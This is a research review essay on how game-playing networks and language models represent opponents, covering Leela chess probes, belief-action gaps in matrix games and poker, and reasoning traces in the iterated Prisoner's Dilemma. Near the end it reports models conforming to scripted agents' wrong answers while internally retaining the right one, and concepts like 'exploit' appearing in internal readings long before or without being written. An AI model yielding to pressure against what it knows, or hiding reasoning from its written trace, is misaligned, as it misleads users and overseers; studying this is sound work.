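The closest result comes from a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the network's layers into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and tested which features changed the choice of move. In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues found that features for the squares a black rook was defending influenced the network's assessment of the checkmate. They attribute the low figure to too much weight on defensive considerations around a pawn on g2. So information about the opponent's resources affects the choice of move, at least in this case. But which squares a rook defends is a fact about the current position, and a network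 could use it without predicting any reply.

### Longer lines and rival first moves

Cruz also looked further ahead, collecting 2,200 longer puzzles to test the player's seventh move. Patching showed effects for the fifth move and small ones for the seventh. Seven moves ahead is probably close to the network's limit, because the probe for the seventh move was only slightly better than the same probe on an untrained network.

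The mechanism is less general than the first results suggested. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate. In lines without checkmate, a different head in the same layer matters more. When the first three moves land on three different squares, no single head matters much more than the others. The network may have several narrower routines for common tactical patterns, and Cruz does not claim to have distinguished true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

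A player who plans should also compare alternatives. Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and found about 600 that met all the search conditions. Patching the follow-up to one first move often made the network more likely to choose the other. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, but the effects were small, and the four groups that Cruz plotted contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

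For studying opponent models, alternative replies by the opponent are more interesting than alternative first moves by the player. Cruz kept only positions in which, after either first move, the network gave a single reply a probability of at least 70%. The experiment therefore shows two plans by the player, each with one expected reply. It can't show whether the network ever represents two possible replies to the same move, which it would need to do to represent uncertainty about what an opponent will choose.

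### When the network finds the solution and plays something else

A line that the network has worked out may still not determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to each layer in turn, with the contributions of all later layers switched off. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected with the same filters.

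The network seemed to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles too. Patching the follow-up's square again had an outsized effect, and probes found the follow-up up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. To see how often the correct move depended on looking ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected the follow-up and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the single connection in the layer-12 head removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting the matching connection in a layer-13 head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting other connections as a control did so in less than 10%. The first two figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes, but many solutions could still have come from simpler patterns.

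Most of the forgotten solutions (87%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. They estimated which direction in the activations makes the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Shifting the activations in random directions had much less effect.

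I would not read the 71.7% as a measure of how often caution overrides a solution. With the same push, the network solved 34% of the puzzles in the separate set, where the solution had never ranked first at any layer. The push therefore probably works partly by making the network favor riskier moves, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice.

 

The opponent's threats, like the squares a rook defends, follow from the board position. A network can therefore give them too much weight without representing how this particular opponent will play.

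### A best reply is not a particular opponent

Leela learned from games that earlier versions played against themselves, using search to choose each move. The search rates a position by the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and flips the sign at every turn, so what is good for one side is equally bad for the other. As the search continues, it spends more of its time on the opponent's best replies. The network learned to match how often the search tried each move, so it learned from a process that assumes strong play by both sides.

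Against a real opponent, this assumption can give the wrong answer. Suppose a solid move gives you a 55% chance of winning, while another move sets a trap. If the opponent finds the right reply to the trap, your chance is 40%, and if not, it is 95%. When the opponent goes wrong with probability q, the trap is worth

q × 95% + (1 − q) × 40%,

which is more than 55% once q exceeds about 27%. Against someone who falls for it half the time, the trap wins 67.5% of games. A player who assumes the best reply never sets it, while a player with a good model of the opponent sets it for some people and not for others.

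The network that Jenner and colleagues studied could not make this distinction. They had retrained it to ignore earlier positions so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. As a result, it gives the same output for a given position whoever the opponent is. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network, which also receives the seven previous positions. These might contain a few clues about the opponent, but in training the opponent was always another strong copy of Leela, so there was little to learn from them.

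The puzzles also could not distinguish between the best reply, the reply most people would choose and the reply this opponent intends, because all three are the same move when there is only one sensible reply. A probe that finds that move could be detecting any of the three.

### The same position with different opponents

To tell them apart, a researcher would keep the position fixed and change only the opponent. The network must receive some information about the opponent, as Maia-2 does through its rating input. The results of Jiao and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the opponent's rating, because both players' ratings always changed together. Maia-3, which Litman studied, may be the better choice because, like Leela, it keeps a vector for each square.

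The researcher would choose positions like the trap, where strong and weak players tend to reply differently, and train a probe to predict the reply before the network has moved. The label has to be the reply rather than the opponent's rating, because the rating is already in the input. If the network represents only the best reply, the probe's prediction should stay the same at every opponent rating. If it represents what an opponent of that rating would do, the prediction should shift towards the mistake as the rating falls.

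Patching could then test whether the network uses the prediction. The researcher would copy the activations on the reply's square from a run with a weak opponent into a run with a strong one. The board is identical in both, so any change in the chosen move must come from the opponent's rating. The rating may be present on every square, so this patch would have to affect the move more than the same patch on other squares. A null result would be hard to interpret, because Maia-3 predicts what people play, and people may not adjust to their opponents very much. Predicting replies would be more useful to a network trained to win against many different opponents.

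Even a clear success would show only a model of the opponent's skill, and two players with the same rating can have different plans. Testing for intentions would require opponents of equal strength that randomly choose and record a plan at the start of each game, such as which side of the board to attack. The network would have to take the full move list as input. The researcher would then find pairs of games that reach the same position under different plans and test whether a probe can tell the plans apart, and whether it does so better than a classifier that uses the move list directly.

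## Beliefs about opponents in language models that play games

Chess networks usually receive little information about who is playing. An experimenter can give a language model a prompt describing the rules, the opponent and every earlier move, and can change any of these without retraining the model. Language models also answer questions, so researchers can compare the belief a probe recovers from a model's activations (its internal belief) with the belief the model states when asked (its verbal belief).

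Sobotka and colleagues made this comparison for three models with public weights, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They prompted the models to reply with only a move, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

### What each game hides

In the matrix games, the payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. The hidden variable was the probability that the opponent chose A, which stayed the same in every round. Sobotka and colleagues created each history by giving both players random fixed strategies and simulating up to 30 rounds, so the language model chose only the next move and none of the earlier ones. In a separate test, the models were given a zero-sum game with no history, and the probe had to recover its Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium can be calculated from the payoffs alone, so this tests whether the model does that calculation internally, not whether it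 represents a particular opponent.

The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker. Three language models each start with 100 chips, receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden variable is an opponent's card. A player who ignored the betting would guess it correctly about one time in 19.

Four language models play The Chameleon. They all see a list of 16 possible secret words, but one player, the chameleon, doesn't know which word is correct. The other players try to identify the chameleon, who tries to infer the word. A chameleon who gets caught can still win by guessing the word, so the others try to give clues that are neither too obvious nor too vague.

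These variables include an opponent's strategy, card and role, but not an opponent's intention, such as a plan to bluff on a particular hand.

For most of the variables, Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. They used 4,000 matrix games, 2,000 poker games and 1,168 games of The Chameleon, and kept a fifth of each for testing. To get the model's verbal belief, they gave it the same information followed by a question, such as which card Player 0 was most likely to have.

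### Internal beliefs compared with verbal ones

The internal belief was more accurate than the verbal one for four of the five variables. The table's last column gives the raw-input baseline, which Sobotka and colleagues tried only for Llama in the matrix games.

| Game | Hidden variable | More accurate belief | Formula fitted to the prompt's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | How often the opponent plays A | Internal | Almost as good as the probe |
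| Matrix games | The Nash equilibrium | Internal | Near chance |
| Poker | An opponent's card | Internal | Not reported |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Internal | Not reported |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Verbal | Not reported |

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information about their opponents than appears in their answers. The pattern also held for full-precision versions of the Qwen models and, in most cases, for versions not trained to follow instructions. It also held when the prompt described the matrix game as a business decision by a chief executive.

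The comparison favours the probe, which is trained on many labelled games, while the language model has to answer without any examples. Suppose the models tend to bet 20 chips only with cards above 15. A probe can learn this habit from 1,300 training games labelled with every card. The language model has to infer what such a bet means from one unfinished game. Part of the difference between the two beliefs may therefore come from what the probe learned about the players.

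Training the probe seems to matter, because the secret word was the only variable for which it had no training and the only one for which the verbal belief was better. Sobotka and colleagues explain that an ordinary linear probe was unsuitable because the words have no natural order. There were also 1,168 words (73 categories of 16) for 1,168 games, so a classifier with separate weights for each word would have had almost no examples to learn from. The researchers instead compared the activations with the model's own vector for each candidate word and took the closest match. This method is cruder than a trained probe, so its failure doesn't show that the models lacked the information. But the internal belief has not yet outperformed the verbal one in a comparison where neither method had used labelled games.

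A fairer test would give both sides the same help. A researcher could use the training games to correct consistent errors in the model's verbal answers, or add some finished games to the prompt with the cards revealed.

The verbal beliefs may also have been poor because the models had to answer immediately. Sobotka and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions. These models could reason in writing before answering, and their verbal beliefs were much more accurate in almost every task. Their weights are not public, so nobody outside the companies can compare their answers with a probe's output.

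### What the models work out for themselves

Identifying an opponent's type takes more inference than estimating how often the opponent plays A. In one version of the matrix game, the prompt describes two possible opponent types, for example one that plays A 28% of the time and another that plays it 63%. The model has to infer from the history which type it faces.

A long run of As here suggests that the opponent is the second type, but it would suggest the first type if the prompt had listed the two strategies in the opposite order. A linear formula can't be right in both cases because it gives each A a fixed weight. It would need to multiply the number of As by the difference between the two strategies, which a weighted sum can't do. This is why the formula failed to predict the opponent's type. The probe on Llama's activations did well, so Llama must have combined the history with the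 candidate strategies in computing those activations.

The probe's results at different depths also suggest that the models compute the type. Sobotka and colleagues measured how much shorter a message listing the true types could be if its receiver already had the activations. Activations from the early layers did not shorten the message. Those from Llama's layer 40 shortened it by a factor of 1.85, and those from the best layer of gpt-oss by only 1.20. This evidence is not conclusive, because information from the rest of the prompt takes several layers to reach the last token even if the model only copies it. Comparisons with an untrained copy of the model, or with a non-linear formula fitted to the prompt, would help show how much of the inference the model learned to do.

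The evidence is weaker for opponents' cards. Sobotka and colleagues did not fit a formula to the record of bets, so their poker probe, like Mohan's rummy probe, may be accurate because of information that is explicit in the input.

### When the inference takes several steps

The models had more trouble when identifying the opponent's type took more than one step. Sobotka and colleagues compared three versions of the task, in each of which a random guess is right half the time:

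- One step: the prompt gives a strategy for each type, and the model has to match the history to one of them.
- Two steps: each round is either red or blue, and each type has a separate strategy for each colour.
- Three steps: the prompt gives a payoff table for each type, and the model has to work out the equilibrium strategy for each table before matching it to the history.

Probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time with one step and less than 65% with two. With three steps, accuracy either stayed at about that level or fell further, in some cases almost to chance. Verbal beliefs became less accurate too. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, which makes it less likely that the information was present in a form that linear probes miss.

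Models may also do worse on a harder task because the history contains less evidence. This probably doesn't explain the drop from one step to two, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two steps than with one when they could reason in writing, so the two-step prompts must have contained enough evidence for a better answer. Evidence might still be lacking with three steps, since two payoff tables can have similar equilibrium strategies, which would make the types hard to tell apart even for a perfect reasoner.

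The models' moves followed a different pattern. When the prompts for all three versions included payoffs, the models chose the best response to the opponent's true type less often with two steps than with one. But with three steps, where the type was hardest to decode, Llama chose it 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, both more often than with one step. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out its type.

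A simpler explanation is that the high rates with three steps may depend mostly on how the researchers counted ties and on how easy the remaining games were. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who mixes A and B at the equilibrium rate makes both of the player's actions equally good. One of the example prompts has an opponent type whose equilibrium strategy is to play A about 50.5% of the time. Against it, A and B both earn 6.4 points on average, so either is a best response. If the equilibrium is a single action instead, the opponent repeats it every round, and the best reply is easy to find from the history.

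### Which past moves are easiest to recover

To see how Llama encodes the history, Sobotka and colleagues probed it in round 15 for each of the opponent's earlier moves. The probe learned to decode the first and latest moves almost perfectly after about 20 passes through its training data. It learned more slowly for the moves in between, and slowest for those in the middle.

Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, every round is equally informative, so there is no good reason to favour the first and latest rounds. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent might exploit such a bias by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but they did not test this. How quickly a probe learns to decode a move also doesn't show how much that move affects the model's decision, since a move that is harder to decode may still influence it.

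### How far one move should shift a belief

A model can be right about its opponent on average and still respond badly to new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the correct size of each change. Suppose an opponent of type 1 plays A 80% of the time and one of type 2 plays it 40% of the time. The two are equally likely at first, and then the opponent plays A. The probability of type 1 should rise to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%.

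It is easier to compare such changes on the scale of log odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. The correct change is then always the logarithm of how much better one type predicted the move than the other did:

expected update = ln(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.69.

This holds whatever the model believed before. Now suppose a probe's reading for type 1 goes from 50% to 60%. The observed change is

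observed update = ln(0.6 / 0.4) − ln(0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

The belief has moved in the right direction but only about 59% as far as it should have, which is called under-updating.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient, the correlation between expected and observed updates, to summarise many such comparisons. A value of 1 means that the two are perfectly proportional, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Because a correlation ignores scale, a model that always moved 59% as far as it should would still score 1. The slope of the line through the same points shows the size of the updates, and would be 0.59 for that model and 1 for a perfect reasoner.

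In a study that did not use games, Imran and colleagues measured, for example, how much more likely a model rated Jane Austen than Shakespeare to be someone's favourite author after the person said they preferred "social observers". In five families of models with up to 15 billion parameters, larger models were generally more coherent, with coefficients of up to 0.74. Every model updated too little, and the slopes listed in the paper range from 0.30 to 0.48.

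Sobotka and colleagues calculated the coefficient for each round, using both internal and verbal beliefs. In early rounds, internal beliefs were much more coherent than verbal ones, and Llama's slope in the matrix games was close to 1. Coherence then declined, and for internal beliefs it fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope also fell below 1, which means the model increasingly under-reacted to new moves. The verbal beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became less coherent, but more slowly.

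One possible cause is that the models track the share of As rather than the total evidence. The share is 75% both for three As in four rounds and for nine in twelve, but with the two types above, the first record makes type 1 about 73% likely and the second makes it 95% likely. A model that encoded only the share would assign type 1 the same probability in both cases. Each new move would also change the share less than the one before, so the model would appear to under-update more as the game went on. A researcher could test this by probing for the share and the number of As separately.

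In the matrix games, this under-updating may do little harm, because the best move is often the same whether type 1 is 73% or 95% likely. It would matter more against an opponent who changed strategy halfway through.

The declines in poker and The Chameleon are harder to interpret. The prompts don't list how often an opponent bets with each card, so Sobotka and colleagues took these probabilities from the opposing language model by telling it that it held each card in turn. A player that reasoned perfectly could still get a low score if it was mistaken about its opponent's habits.

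### From belief to move

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models act on their internal beliefs by steering them with the probes' weights. In the matrix games, they pushed the activations towards a different opponent strategy and checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent in the prompt actually has that strategy. A random change would move it closer about half the time.

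Steering succeeded in around 70% of matrix games, but it did no better than chance in The Chameleon or in poker with gpt-oss. The Chameleon result is unsurprising, because the researchers steered with the same crude comparison of word vectors that had failed to recover the secret word. The 70% figure is some evidence that the decoded strategy affects the choice of move, but it measures only how often play moved in the right direction, not how far.

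A second test needed no steering. Given a belief b about what the opponent will do, the best response is the action a with the highest expected payoff,

Σ_a′ b(a′) × u(a, a′),

where a′ is the opponent's action and u is the payoff. Sobotka and colleagues calculated this response from each model's internal belief and compared it with what the model did. Following the internal belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of matrix games. On a scale where random choice is 0% and perfect play against the true strategy is 100%, Llama reached 34.4%. Best-responding to its internal belief would have taken it to about 97.5%. Sobotka and colleagues call this failure to turn beliefs into good moves the belief-action gap.

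The models clearly played badly, but much of their bad play was unrelated to their opponents. In one example prompt, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on what the opponent does, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better against any opponent. With random payoffs, half of all games have an action that is better whatever the opponent does, and a player needs no belief about the opponent to choose it.

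In the other half, the payoffs alone are often a good guide. A player could ignore the history, assume that the opponent is equally likely to play A or B, and pick the action with the higher average payoff. With random payoffs and strategies, as in the probing experiment, this player would reach about 87% on the same scale. Llama could therefore cover most of the distance between its 34.4% and good play without any opponent model, and would need the internal belief only for roughly the last tenth.

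Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response, its probability was often above 90%, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The bias towards A remained even when the prompt listed B first. This bias lowers payoffs no matter how good the model's beliefs are.

This may be why telling the models what they already encoded did not reliably help. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the internal belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed a great deal and the letter bias weakened, but payoffs did not consistently improve. One would expect this result if the models' main problem was comparing payoffs rather than lacking a belief to act on.

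GPT-5.4 mini, tested without written reasoning, did much better. Choosing the best response to its stated belief about the opponent would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

To isolate a language model's use of its beliefs about an opponent, a researcher could choose payoffs for which the best action depends on the opponent, then change only the history of play. A model that uses those beliefs should switch actions when the history favours a different reply. The researcher can check this from the model's actions alone, then use a probe to help explain cases in which the model fails to switch.

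### Is the decoded belief the model's own?

A probe finds one direction in the activations that predicts the truth. The model may use a different direction, or many at once, to choose its move. A weak effect from steering would then show only that the researchers had changed the wrong direction, or too few directions.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that this would still leave a belief-action gap. The attention heads and other parts of a transformer layer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can access anything a linear probe can recover. If a model has an accurate estimate available and doesn't use it, it has failed to turn information into action, whatever the internal cause. They add that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering, and that the models also failed to act on their verbal beliefs.

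This is a good defence of the claim that the models waste information, but a less convincing one of the claim that they fail to act on what they believe. A later layer could take the same weighted sum as the probe, but it may not.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss 20B navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door, but no opponents. Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes could detect with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The model still made poor moves. In three cases they describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but walked into it anyway.

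Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves by steering along a direction associated with a particular action. This produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. They do not conclude that the model ignores the information there, because other edits might have worked. A random-direction control would also have made the 70% in the matrix games easier to interpret.

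In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over facts that a player can't observe, and Sobotka and colleagues use the word in this sense. They chose accuracy as their criterion because a game has a true answer to compare with, and they say they don't mean belief in the philosophical or psychological sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether language models have degrees of belief at all, since the probabilities they produce are about words rather than about whether something is true. Probes avoid part of this objection because they don't rely on word probabilities, but their numbers still come from a formula that researchers fitted to the true answers.

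A probe's accuracy at predicting the true cards is an awkward criterion for studying deception. Suppose an opponent bluffs and the model folds because it believes, in the ordinary sense, that the opponent has a high card. A probe trained on the true cards might predict a low card, because such bets were often bluffs in its training games. The probe is designed to make the best available estimate of the true card, so it may miss the false belief that explains the fold.

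One way to look for false beliefs would be to train a probe to predict the model's own answers. Sobotka and colleagues did this in the matrix games and found that the models' stated beliefs were easier to decode than the truth. The answer probe could be compared with a truth probe in games where an opponent had misled the model. If steering with the answer probe changed the model's moves more than steering with the truth probe, the representation it found would be the better candidate for the belief behind those moves.

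### Opponent models in long poker sessions

Experiments without probes show that language models can form opponent models over many hands and write them down. In *Readable Minds* (2026), Lin and Hou had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 100 hands of Texas hold'em per session. Some copies could keep notes between hands, and these notes began with labels such as "aggressive player" and progressed to predictions, such as what it meant when a particular opponent stopped betting. Some copies also wrote about what an opponent thought of them.

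Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, because agents without it scored zero on their scale in every session. The design largely guaranteed that result, since another language model assigned the scores by reading the agents' notes, and the agents without memory were not allowed to write any. Those agents might have formed models of their opponents without writing them down.

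It is also unclear how good the written models were. Only 55.4% of 56 labels correctly described how an opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is not significantly better than guessing. All the players were copies of the same model, so there may have been few lasting differences between them. After writing a label, agents changed their play about twice as much as agents without memory did at arbitrary points, but this difference was not significant on the main test.

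There is better evidence that language models use written profiles of their opponents. For *TriEx* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues had poker agents keep numerical ratings of each opponent's traits, which the agents could see whenever they chose a move. They then changed one rating and nothing else. Changing the rating for aggressiveness altered the agent's action in 26% of cases, and changing risk tolerance did so in 27%. The shifts were in the expected direction almost 90% of the time. They also reran each unchanged decision to see how often the action varied by chance.

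A belief written in the prompt is much easier to change than one that has to be found in the activations. But the experiment shows only that the agents respond to a profile they are given. It doesn't show that they would form and use one without being asked. The profiles were also more reliable for some traits than others. Different models came to rank opponents' aggressiveness similarly but disagreed about their tolerance for risk, which is harder to observe directly.

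Opponent notes don't always lead to better results. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) compared sessions that models started with notes from an earlier session to sessions they started without notes. The notes were associated with a gain of 115 chips per session for GPT-5.4, a loss of 109 for Kimi K2 and a loss of 43 for Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten pairs of sessions for each model, none of these differences was statistically significant.

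A much larger set of games could settle whether language models adapt to particular opponents. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player poker in sessions of 100 hands. The models could see the session's full history, and both players' cards were revealed after every hand, even after a fold. The published results focus on win rates and playing styles, which can't distinguish a model that adapts from one that simply plays well. Comparing a model's early and late hands against different opponents would help, because a model that adapts should play them all similarly at first and more differently as the session goes on. The revealed cards would also provide labels for probing any of the ten models whose weights are public.

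## From written reasoning to the chosen move

Sobotka and colleagues found their belief-action gap in models that had to move without writing reasoning first. A reasoning model writes dozens of sentences before it moves, so researchers can follow how its estimate of the opponent changes and when it settles on a move. Two studies from 2026 trace this process in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one through the sentences of the written reasoning and the other through the layers of the network.

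### Five opponents in a repeated dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Both studies used these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the opponent |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the opponent | 1 point each |

In a single round, defecting earns you more whatever the opponent does, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. In the iterated version, the same two players meet again and again, and the best choice depends on how the opponent reacts. For *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with public weights, play against programs that followed five fixed rules:

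- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Random: cooperate half the time.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the model's previous move.
- Grim: cooperate until the model defects once, then defect forever.

Defecting is the best reply to the first three but a mistake against tit-for-tat. The prompt gives each round a 70% chance of leading to another, so constant cooperation with tit-for-tat earns an expected 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points, while constant defection earns 5 + 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 7.3. The same calculation applies to grim until the model first defects. After that, grim always defects, and the model's best reply is to keep defecting too. With tit-for-tat, a player stuck in mutual defection can cooperate once, earn nothing that round, and then return to mutual cooperation for an expected total of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, compared with 3.3 for defecting forever.

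The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, 250 games in all. The prompt never named the game or the opponent's rule, and it listed only the ten most recent rounds.

### Belief and action after each sentence

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which of the five types the opponent was and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability of each answer letter, which measures a verbal belief rather than an internal one. Listing the options may also help the model recognise a type it would not have thought of itself.

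In round 14 of one game against the program that always cooperates, the model's first ten sentences repeated the prompt. The probability of the correct type began to rise when the model wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds. It then fluctuated as the model reread the record, and settled around sentence 34. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting jumped and stayed high until the end.

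To find out which sentences mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time, ran the model over the remaining text, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed in each later sentence. They measured this change using the KL divergence, Σ p × ln(p / q), where p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the removal. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Defect" from 90% to 50%, and "Cooperate" is the only alternative, the divergence is 0.37. A drop to 88% gives 0.002. Neighbouring sentences nearly always affect each other, so they counted a pair as dependent only if its divergence was at least eight times the average for sentences that far apart.

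In the round 14 example, the later sentences in which the belief settled depended on the earlier sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation. This intervention on the text shows that the model's predictions for later sentences depend on earlier ones, but not whether its belief about the opponent decides the move.

### Belief tends to settle first

The table gives results from before the reasoning starts and after it ends. A belief counts as settled once it stays near its final value, and the last column shows how far through the reasoning this happened in the median round.

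| Opponent | Correct type, before and after | Probability of the best move, before and after | Belief settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperate | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% | 40% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% | 88% |

The choice of action settled at about 98%, almost at the end of the reasoning.

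Reasoning seems to help the model play well against four of the five opponents, but a model that simply became more inclined to defect as it reasoned would get similar results. Defecting is the best reply to three of those four, and to grim after the first defection. Reasoning also raised the probability of defecting against tit-for-tat from 29% to 65%. The model's play against the random program was close to the best possible even though it identified that program only 26% of the time.

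Tit-for-tat is the more informative case because defecting is the wrong move against it. The model tended to cooperate in rounds where it concluded that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat, and to defect in the others. This fits the idea that belief shapes action, though a history of mutual defection could lead the model both to misidentify its opponent and to defect, without one causing the other.

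Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube tested whether belief or action changed first. They checked whether a change in belief at one sentence helped predict a later change in action, after controlling for earlier changes in action, then ran the test in reverse. Belief predicted action better than action predicted belief for every opponent and every delay they tried. The difference was largest for the program that always cooperates (0.168 in standardised units) and smallest for grim (0.032).

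This predictive lead is weaker evidence than a causal test would provide. The model usually reviewed the record, named the opponent's type, worked out payoffs and then decided, so the belief would come before the decision even if the decision depended directly on the record. A causal test would change "tit-for-tat" to "always defects" in the sentence that names the opponent's type, leave the record unchanged, and let the model continue from there. If the belief affects the decision, the model should defect more often.

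### Did the model abandon the right answer?

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong type, the model had given the correct one earlier. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube describe this as a failure to hold on to a correct belief. In round 10 of one game, tit-for-tat was the clear favourite from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. The model then reread one of its earlier defections, abandoned that answer within a few sentences, and did not return to it.

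The 94.6% is hard to interpret. The model's answers vary widely early on, and it already answered "tit-for-tat" in 49% of these rounds before it had done any reasoning. With dozens of readings per round, it would often give the correct answer at some point by chance. A useful comparison would be how often it answered "tit-for-tat" at some point when playing the other four programs.

The ten-round window can also remove the evidence needed to tell opponent types apart. If the visible rounds show only mutual defection, the opponent could be tit-for-tat, grim or the program that always defects, and even a perfect reasoner would give each a probability of about one in three. In tit-for-tat games, the average probability given to the correct type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, as mutual defections filled the window. Some of that decline may be a reasonable response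 to lost evidence.

The move was still a mistake. Only tit-for-tat would answer a cooperative move with cooperation, so the model could have cooperated once to test for it. The test would lose one point against the other two programs and gain more than three against tit-for-tat, so it was worthwhile at those odds. A researcher could separate bad inference from missing evidence by calculating the correct probabilities from the ten visible rounds and scoring the model against them.

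### Reading words from the middle layers

A model may also respond to ideas it never writes down. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube looked for such ideas with the Jacobian lens, which builds on the older logit lens.

A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by an output matrix W, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies W to an earlier layer's activations, much as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela's output stage. But earlier layers may store information in a different form from the final layer, which can make these scores misleading. Suppose each layer holds just two numbers, and W uses the first as the score for "round" and the second as the score for "punish". If a middle layer stores the idea of punishment as (3, 0), and later layers move the 3 to second place, the logit lens will wrongly give "round" the higher score.

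The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers usually do. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in the earlier layer changes slightly. Researchers average these tables over many texts, and over the current position and all later ones, to get one matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes

scores = W × norm(J × h),

where h is the activations and norm is the model's own rescaling step. In the example, J moves the 3 to second place, and the lens shows "punish".

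The reading is approximate because J is an average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens replaces the rest of the network with a linear formula, and that the error is largest in early layers, where most of the network still lies ahead. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

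Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube recorded the lens's top 20 tokens at every position and sorted the most common ones into seven families of words. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In 97% of the rounds where the lens showed the family that includes "vulnerable" and "sucker", the written reasoning contained none of that family's words.

Two of the families varied with the opponent. The researchers divided each round's reasoning into 40 segments, and words about punishment appeared in 70% of segments against tit-for-tat but only 56% against the program that always defects. They appeared most often, in 74% of segments, against the random program, which never punishes anyone. The words may therefore reflect an uneven record of moves more than the opponent's rule. A word such as "exploit" is also ambiguous about who is exploiting whom.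 Against a program that always cooperates, it could describe the model's own plan.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) show how to make such readings more convincing. They asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, then had three scripted agents insist on a wrong answer. They chose which layers to read before testing, then measured how much more often "Spain", which nobody had written, ranked among the lens's top 100 tokens than an unrelated control did. In models that gave in to the group, the difference was 0.85 for one and 0.22 and 0.24 for two others, so some trace of the original reasoning remained.

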